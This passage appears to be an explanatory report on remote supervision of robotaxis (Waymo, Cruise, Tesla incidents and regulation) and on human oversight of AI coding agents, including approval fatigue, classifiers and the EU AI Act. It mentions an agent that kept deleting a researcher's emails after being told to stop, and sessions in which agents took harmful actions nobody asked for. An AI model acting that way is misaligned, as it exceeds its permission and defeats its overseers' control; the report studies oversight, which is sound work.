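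A centre's capacity also differs from a person's because its managers can reduce demand as well as answer it. French law recognises something like this managerial role. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, it distinguishes the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures. But suspending a service takes time to reduce demand, because the cars are still on the street. In San Francisco, reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

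Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can mark a region as having a blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should shorten the queue, but it also means that people will check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark junctions during a blackout. That may well be an improvement, since the cars crossed thousands of such junctions and the wait for confirmation caused much of the trouble. But Waymo is addressing a shortage of supervision partly by reducing the amount of it, and whether that is justified depends on how well the software handles those junctions alone.

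Waymo was less forthcoming about staffing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Jain said at the hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company analyses demand and can add assistants to match it. Another Waymo manager could not tell San Francisco's elected legislators how many staff the company had added to handle surges.

### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck again, this time in traffic leaving a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Reports of the number vary. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens and quoted a witness who saw about 20. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the number at around a dozen, and Waymo said only "several". According to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026), Waymo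 has confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but not how many.

Koopman gave ABC7 two possible reasons why remote help might not have been enough. One was the same as in December, that if 100 cars stop at once, there are too few assistants to free them all. The other was that cars might have lost their data link to the centre. Many people in the area had reported losing mobile phone service, and a car that cannot reach the centre gets no help, however many assistants are available. Neither Waymo nor the city has published figures for requests or waiting times that night, so it is unclear how much either problem contributed.

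Some of the cars would have been stuck even with a perfect link and an assistant each, because the road ahead was full. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reported that tow trucks could not get through the traffic either, and that some removals took three to four hours. The bridge closure and larger crowds than the city expected also contributed to the traffic. Rafael Mandelman, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called Waymo's cars only one part of a "stew of bad things", although he wants the state to consider banning them during major events.

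The cars also blocked one another. In SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a resident describes a row of robotaxis waiting behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving round it, and a long line of human drivers slowly realising that they had to overtake. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, had noticed the same problem during the December power cut, and pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. In a simple pool, an agent might spend a minute finding a path for the fifth car in a row when only the first matters, so somebody needs to see the whole street and decide the order.

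Later that month, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary. He asked for rules requiring companies to keep disabled cars out of travel lanes and adapt their routes and service during emergencies. He also wanted companies to share live data with the city and show through testing that their cars can cope with large events, but none of these requests was for more remote staff.

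### A maximum ratio or a time limit

Some rules nevertheless limit the number of systems per person. In 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued safety guidelines that let fully driverless taxis rely on remote safety staff in designated areas, with the city government's consent. Each person may cover no more than three vehicles. Germany allows a remote driver only one vehicle at a time. In the United States, a person needs a waiver from Part 107 of the aviation rules to act as pilot in command of more than one small drone at once. The Federal Aviation Administration grants such waivers for light shows, in which one pilot may be responsible for hundreds of drones.

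A limit of one vehicle per supervisor makes obvious sense when the supervisor is steering. It is also defensible when the supervisor has to notice problems unprompted, because looking at one vehicle means looking away from the others. Inspectors can check the limit by counting people and vehicles, without access to data that companies would prefer to keep private. The limit also prevents a company from expanding its fleet faster than its staff.

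A fixed ratio is a much poorer rule for people who answer requests. The Chinese limit would require 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000. If each car sent one 30-second request an hour, each person would spend 90 seconds an hour answering and the rest waiting. The Warwick researchers warn that too little work leads to boredom and lapses of attention, just as too much leads to stress and mistakes. The ratio would also treat a car that needs help every ten minutes the same as one that needs it once a week, so a company with better software would still need as many people.

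A ratio of cars to supervisors would not guarantee help in a crisis either. With three cars per person, the queue in December would have been far shorter, but on 4 July the extra staff could not have charged a battery or cleared a road.

A limit on response times is closer to what matters, since the harm to other people usually comes from a car staying in the wrong place for too long. California's 30-second limit for answering emergency crews, which applies from 1 July 2026, addresses the 53-minute call but does not cover requests from the cars themselves. A quick answer does not always get the car moved, either. San Francisco's fire department told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it.

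A time limit for answering the cars' own requests should apply to the worst hour in each city as well as to the whole month, because a company could meet a monthly target even after a disaster. If 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour for 12 hours a day, the fleet would send more than a million a month. Even if every one of the 1,593 long stops in December had involved a late answer, late answers would make up only about 0.15% of the total, and the company would easily pass a rule that 99% of requests must be answered in time.

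Answering quickly can also lead to worse judgement. The agent in Michigan gave a car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus, an error that a test of response time alone would not catch. If a regulator penalises slow answers but not wrong ones, companies will have a reason to push staff to guess quickly.

The right limit also depends on where the car is waiting. A car stopped across a junction may hold up an ambulance within two minutes, whereas a ten-minute wait at the kerb is only a nuisance to the passenger. A rule could allow longer waits for cars that have stopped out of the way, which would encourage companies to design cars that move aside before requesting help. It would also need to cover what happens when nobody answers. Where a fully automated vehicle's safety depends on a remote operator, the European Union already requires the test scenarios for its approval to include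 one in which the operator is absent. But a test with one missing operator would not show what happens when hundreds of cars compete for the same staff.

For that, a regulator would have to look at the fleet as a whole. LexisNexis (2025) reported that Koopman and Missy Cummings, who led the drone and missile studies and now works at George Mason University, want additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco has asked the state for emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and for exercises with city agencies to test them. A ratio doesn't distinguish one fleet of 3,000 cars from a hundred fleets of 30, but a hundred separate companies would be unlikely to have all their cars waiting in the same queue.

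## How remote supervision has worked in robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate depends on its software, its remote staff and the streets it drives on. A low rate may mean that the software rarely errs, that staff catch many of its errors, or that the company keeps to easy roads. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every operator of automated vehicles relies on remote workers, so there is no fleet without them for comparison.

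The word "driverless" can obscure the role of remote staff. A Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covering the company's first 7.1 million miles without a driver, describes the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Remote assistants could help the cars during those miles, but they did not count as drivers. Crash data can therefore show whether the cars and assistants together are safer than ordinary driving, but not how much of the safety comes from the assistants.

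### Driverless cars and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the IIHS of crashes from 2021 to 2024, is the latest independent comparison. The researchers' main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. They therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one after which somebody complained of pain and left the scene.

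IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 of those crashes while driving about 50 million miles without a driver, or roughly one every 780,000 miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places and years, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The researchers could not calculate rates for Cruise, which had 50 such crashes, or Zoox, which had 10, because they lacked mileage figures for both companies.

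*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and finds 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark comes from police records for the areas where Waymo operates, weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

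The results by city are less consistent:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher (small sample) |

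Waymo's injury rate varies little between these cities, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. Most of the variation in Waymo's advantage therefore comes from the benchmark. Some of the variation in the benchmark must reflect real differences between streets, but the IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, although the two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

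Streetsblog USA also complains that human drivers set far too low a bar, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Another possible objection is that robotaxis are newer than most cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

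Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, because an empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a set of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 28%, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. They do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of all kinds, but they probably explain part of its reduction in injury crashes.

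The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong, at least in the places and conditions studied. It does not show that remote assistance works well, because good software combined with mediocre assistance could produce the same result.

### Cars with a monitor

Comparing these cars with robotaxis that have a safety monitor on board would be the obvious way to isolate the value of a supervisor. Most recent cases with a monitor on board come from Tesla. EVwire lists 17 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 miles an hour. Most happened with a monitor in the car, and none caused major injuries. Tesla at first withheld the descriptions of all 17 as confidential. When it released them, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in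 most cases.

Whether seventeen crashes is a good record depends on how far the cars drove. Even with the mileage, it would be wrong to attribute a difference between Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates to the monitors, because the companies use different software and sensors and drive in different places. Companies also tend to keep monitors in the cars they trust least, such as those with new software or in a new city, so a supervised fleet could crash more often than a driverless one even if its monitors regularly prevented crashes.

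Comparing supervised and driverless cars from one company would remove some of these differences. The IIHS counted 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes under supervision, but Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation. Chen and Shladover (2024) instead compared four groups within San Francisco: Uber's human drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruise cars. Staying within one city means the groups drive on more similar streets, but companies still choose which of their cars get a monitor.

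In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Tesla's robotaxis were driving with no safety monitor in the car. According to Futurism, Tesla appeared to have moved the monitors into cars that followed the robotaxis for the whole trip. A database that recorded only who was on board would count these trips as unsupervised.

In at least two of the Austin crashes, Tesla had a monitor in the car and a remote driver at the controls. In July 2025, a monitor asked for support because the car would not move forward (Electrek, 2026). The remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour after a monitor asked for help with navigation. A third crash under remote driving followed in Houston.

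The two Austin crashes pose a problem for both the presence test and the direct access test. In each, one employee was in the car and another could steer it remotely, but neither prevented the collision. The monitor may have assumed that the remote driver had seen the fence, but the published accounts do not confirm this. Electrek sees a pattern in which the software gets stuck, a person takes over and the person crashes. That may be unfair to the remote drivers, who take over only when the car is already in difficulty. Tesla also does not disclose how many times they have taken over without crashing.

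### School buses in Austin

The Austin school bus incident of 12 January 2026 is the best-documented case of a remote assistant giving a wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it drove past after the assistant's reply, and a car behind followed it.

The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the agent looked or why the answer was wrong. It also has not determined whether the software would have set off anyway.

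The incident was one of a series. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* says the agency opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

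In its account of the January incident, the NTSB did not say whether remote staff had a part in any of the other violations. The January incident happened after the update, and the car had already stopped and sent remote staff the right question, so better detection of buses might not have prevented it. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would need to reduce wrong answers from staff or make the car better at rejecting them.

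The series also raises the question of who was watching the fleet as a whole. The bus in Austin had cameras that recorded vehicles passing its stop arms, and much of the public record comes from the school district. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks why Waymo either did not know about the behaviour or did not deal with it before the publicity. Waymo may have known more than it disclosed. If it did not, people could answer requests all day without anyone noticing that the cars were repeatedly breaking the same law.

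An earlier case had a similar cause. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a Waymo car ran a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while trying to avoid the car. No injuries were reported.

Sometimes remote staff can help only after a collision. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out from between cars queuing near a school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that the Waymo was going 17 miles an hour and braked, but still hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB describes no contact with remote staff before the impact. A remote agent helped afterwards, but could not have controlled whether the car hit the child.

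### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Koopman attributes the second movement to the software having misclassified the type of crash. The car alerted Cruise's remote operations centre but started to pull over without waiting for a reply. The remote staff therefore had no chance to intervene in the dragging, regardless of what they could see on their screens.

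Pulling over is usually what a car should do after a minor collision, and it is a common way to reach a minimal-risk condition. Here the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk made the situation much worse, and only someone who knew where the woman was could have seen that. A remote assistant with a good view and the power to hold the car still might have prevented the dragging, but the car would have had to wait, and its software did not classify the situation as one that required waiting.

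Koopman adds a hypothetical case in which the car waited and an operator in Arizona told it to pull over, ignoring signs that someone was underneath. Few people would consider that operator blameless, even though the operator only gave advice.

Cruise's reporting of the crash damaged the company, as did the crash itself. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA, omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

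### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Tesla told him that the answer would reveal trade secrets. According to etn.se, Waymo did not want competitors to learn how mature its technology was.

The seven companies were more open about who does the work. Waymo was the only one with remote assistants overseas. Its staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. At Motional, every assistant has an American licence except a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that Waymo trains all its assistants in American traffic rules and tests them for drugs and alcohol. Tesla requires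 background checks and an active licence.

The companies' answers about latency were incomplete. Nuro gave a one-way figure of 200 milliseconds, and Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. There is no federal standard for latency, and Markey's staff concluded that each company had in effect set its own limit.

Markey's report treats overseas staff as a particular danger, and raises the possibility that the agent in the Austin incident lacked an American licence or was looking at outdated video. But that agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and presumably had an American licence, since Waymo's exception on licences applies to its overseas staff. Outdated video is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus had its stop arms out from before the car sent its question until after the car drove past. The clearest known error therefore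 does not support the claim that overseas staff make worse decisions, though there may be other good reasons to require remote staff to work in the country where the cars drive, such as making them easier to hold to account.

Two wrong answers from Waymo's remote assistants have become public in two years, one about a traffic light and one about a school bus. Their significance depends on a missing number, which is how many requests the assistants answer. Two known errors would reveal very little about general performance if the assistants answer a million requests a month, but would be more worrying if they answer a few thousand. There may also be errors that nobody outside the company has noticed, particularly where no bus camera was recording.

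### Whether advice can be harmless

The industry argues that remote assistance is not a safety function. That argument depends on the cars ignoring dangerous advice, and all seven companies told Markey that theirs would. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the person giving it had been looking at old images.

This defence is probably sound for many requests, such as those asking Waymo's assistants to check whether a car's cabin is clean. A car can also reject some bad advice, such as a path into a wall that its sensors can detect. The defence is weakest when the car requests information that it can't determine itself. If it can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer "No".

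Koopman lists other questions of this kind that a remote assistant may have to answer: whether an object is a person or an optical illusion, what a police officer's hand signal means, or whether a car can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. Koopman distinguishes these decisions from checking a cabin for litter because a wrong answer can harm other road users.

Koopman also thinks the industry's position has a commercial purpose. If assistants have no responsibility for safety, companies can hire cheaper, less qualified people and give them less reliable equipment. Koopman expects some company to eventually hand the job to a chatbot. These are predictions about incentives, and Waymo's training and drug tests are some evidence against the worst of them. But Waymo chose these measures itself, and a lower-cost competitor might not adopt them.

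Missy Cummings, who led the drone and missile studies, objects to the secrecy. According to Futurism, she told Wired that companies have an incentive to hide how often remote assistants interact with the cars, because the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

She may be right about the motive, but the number of requests would be an ambiguous measure of capability. A cautious car may request confirmation when it is already almost certain, while a worse car might send fewer requests because it fails to detect when it needs help. If regulators published only the number of requests, companies could improve their figures by making cars request help less often, which would increase the risk of another case like Cruise's.

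A company could test the industry's claim that advice is harmless by running recorded requests through a simulator with deliberately wrong answers and counting how often the software refuses to proceed. If it nearly always refuses when proceeding would be dangerous, the claim is largely right. None of the seven companies appears to have given Markey such results.

### The data a fair comparison would need

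Much of the missing information is basic. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for one up-to-date record for each crash, standard codes for damage and crash type, and an end to withholding entire descriptions.

The letter also asked NHTSA to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, because current crash records can be seriously misleading on this point. Each crash report has a field for the type of driver or operator. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" for driverless operation, while Cruise entered "Remote". A researcher who counted only "None" as driverless would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. "Remote" is also ambiguous, because it may cover someone who was actively driving. According to Electrek, Tesla used the field to report that someone was driving remotely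 in the Houston crash.

Written descriptions can fill some gaps, but the companies write them. Jang found that in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the description did not mention the injury. A company can presumably also leave out a remote assistant's answer, unless a regulator requires the company to include it. The public knows what the agent said in Austin because the NTSB investigated.

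Even with better crash records, isolating the effect of supervision would require a company to run the same software on the same streets at the same times, and randomly assign supervisors to some of the cars. At Waymo's rate of 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles, each group would need to drive nearly 40 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect if supervisors halved the number of crashes. If they prevented only a fifth, each group would need about 280 million miles, slightly more than all the driverless miles Waymo had reported by June 2026.

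Companies could provide an answer sooner by reporting more frequent events, such as traffic violations, near misses and hard braking, for cars with and without a supervisor, along with the miles each group drove. For remote assistance, the useful records are the car's request, what the person could see, their answer, how long they took and what the car did next. An independent reviewer would then have to check a random sample of the answers against the video, along with a sample of ordinary driving in which the car sent no request.

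## Supervising software agents that run on distant servers

Much of the evidence on supervising software agents concerns coding agents, which write and change software. Some of the most detailed comes from Anthropic, which sells such agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise agents that run on Claude, the company's AI model. It includes figures comparable to those that robotaxi companies refuse to release on how often their remote staff intervene.

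### Who controls an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix how an online shop calculates discounts and then put the new code on the live site. The AI model runs in a data centre. The program that carries out the model's commands may run on the developer's laptop or on a rented server, and the shop runs on a third machine elsewhere.

Under the presence test, control would mean standing beside the hardware, but it is unclear which hardware. A technician in the model's data centre could cut the power, but that might also cut off thousands of other customers. The technician does not know what the agent is doing in the shop, and cutting the power would not reverse anything it had already done there. Presence helps mainly when an agent runs on a machine within reach and ignores instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026)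 describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails and did not stop when she told it to. If such an agent runs on a home computer, its owner can switch the computer off.

Direct access usually means holding the credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys the agent uses to log in to other systems. Anyone who can cancel the agent's key to the shop can keep it out from anywhere, even if it ignores instructions. Someone who must approve each action also has direct access, because the agent cannot proceed without them. Some products let the person take over completely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent whose user can take control of the browser and work by hand. Telling an agent to ask first gives much weaker control. The researcher who lost her emails had instructed her agent to "confirm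 before acting", but nothing outside the model enforced the instruction.

To pass the supervision capacity test, the developer must be able to see what the agent is doing, understand it, and stop it or undo the result in time. Undoing matters far more here than on the road, because developers routinely keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them, whereas nobody can reverse a collision. For many software errors, the developer therefore has until the damage becomes permanent to intervene. A wrong discount in a test copy of the shop can go uncorrected for a week without harming anyone, but on the live site it may overcharge the next customer.

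### Approving every action or watching the work

The developer could require the agent to wait for approval before every action, or could let it work, watch a running record of its actions and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

| What the agent does | Approval before every action | Monitoring with the power to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the discount calculation | Developer can read the change before the agent makes it | Developer can read the change afterwards and restore the old version |
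| Runs the tests | Developer approves a routine command | Developer sees whether the tests pass |
| Runs a script that deletes old discount records | Developer can refuse, but the request may show only the script's name | The script may finish before the developer notices it |
| Puts the code on the live site | Developer has a last chance to check | Developer can restore the old site, but some customers may already have paid the wrong price |

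In principle, approval is clearly safer than monitoring, because the agent waits for as long as the developer needs, like a robotaxi that stops somewhere harmless before it sends a request. A developer who monitors the agent has to notice a mistake and intervene before it does damage. In Anthropic's study, the median turn (a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping) lasted about 45 seconds, and a script can delete a table of records much faster than that. But the longest turns have become much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes.

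Checking the finished code is not a substitute for either arrangement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. The corrected discount calculation could be perfect, and a reviewer reading it would still not learn that the old records were gone.

### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

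The testers were not working on their own projects and approving the command did no damage, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published these results when it announced that the classifier would replace most approval requests by default on several of its subscription plans. But the gap is probably too large for these factors to explain all of it.

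The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains this kind of decline by comparing two imaginary safeguards for one coding agent. One sends a person five requests and the other sends hundreds, mostly about harmless actions. The second lets a malicious action through, although it looks safer because a person checks more, since by the three-hundredth request that person is tired and used to clicking "approve". Each unnecessary request uses up some of the limited attention the person needs to catch a dangerous one.

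Even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so tiredness is not the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that approval requests often give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line.

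People seem to read an agent's requests more carefully when they have something meaningful to judge, such as a whole plan rather than a single step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. The comparison is imperfect evidence, since most single actions are harmless and someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

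Approval also worked better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the published figures imply that participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked roughly 60% of the seven. These participants had few requests to read, and more than a third deserved refusal, whereas real coding sessions are more like Anthropic's test, with many harmless requests and very few dangerous ones.

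Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls that mode unsafe in most situations. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less oversight than one that rarely requires it.

### Actions that still justify a request

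Asking a person for approval is worth the interruption when nobody can undo the agent's action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a checkpoint before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. It lists financial transfers, deletion, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders as actions that each need an explicit oversight policy.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Only 0.8% of the 998,481 actions that Anthropic sampled for its February study seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that had to request approval for each irreversible action would send two or three requests over 300 actions, few enough for a person to read each one properly.

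However, Claude itself did the classifying, and nearly half the sample was software engineering. There are also large differences between jobs that the average doesn't show. An agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply. The company using it must either pay someone to read every reply first or accept that some wrong ones will go out.

The type of action is only a rough guide to whether it needs approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners also considered the likely consequences and whether they could reverse them. The study suggests that approval requests should show whether and how a person can roll the action back. Deleting the shop's discount records is a small matter if there is a backup from that morning, but serious if there is no backup. A useful request would state how many records the script will delete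 and when they were last backed up.

### What people notice when they monitor

Experienced users tend to move from approving actions towards monitoring them. In Anthropic's February study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic argues that they still exercise oversight, which it describes as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", almost exactly what Frankfurt said about the driver coasting downhill.

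But interruptions are weak evidence that someone would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. People may also be less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's wider service, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and the company warns that its method overestimates involvement.

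In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what supervisors notice. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained an error that automated checks caught, and sometimes contained one that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the errors that the checks caught, but they often missed the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the error but misread it.

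A supervisor who reacts only to failed tests is in much the same position as a remote assistant who waits for a robotaxi to send a request. If an agent were working on an online shop's code, the developer would return to the screen when a test failed, but a discount that was wrong only for customers with two vouchers might pass every test and go live.

The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

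Replacing approval requests with a classifier may well make agents safer, but it doesn't give a person more control. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the automated check is good enough, the agent needs less human supervision, like Waymo's cars when they cross dark junctions without confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its experiment suggests that they need to do more than click through requests.

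### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act leaves the choice between approval and monitoring largely open. Its oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, so they would not usually cover the shop's coding agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out what Article 14 demands. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

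- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for unexpected performance;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

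Neither article specifies where those people must be. A stop button alone would satisfy a direct access test, but the Act also requires people to understand and monitor the system, which makes it closest to the supervision capacity test. The Act sets no response time, but it requires oversight to be effective and to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Someone who approves every request without reading it can override the system but does not seem to be monitoring it.

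Stopping in a safe state can be as hard for an agent as for a car. An agent that stops halfway through moving a shop's customer records could leave some in the old database and some in the new one. The agent may have to finish or reverse the transfer before it stops.

Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery. A major reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their 2025 deadline for the supporting technical standards. Those standards matter because the Act does not specify how well an overseer must understand a system or how quickly they must be able to stop it.

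### Limits fixed in advance

Baum and Kiener argue in a September 2026 paper that intervening while an agent works or after it has finished is not enough. Their main example is an agent that answers email and schedules meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose most of the agent's benefit, and no single approval request would reveal a pattern across decisions. But a periodic summary could be too coarse to show her what had gone wrong. For example, the agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting, yet over a week turn away mostly students because their requests tend to come at short notice.

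Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do much of their oversight before the agent acts. The group leader would write down the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Technical safeguards would enforce these terms. She would then read the record of the agent's actions, look for patterns and revise the terms, perhaps by giving students' requests priority.

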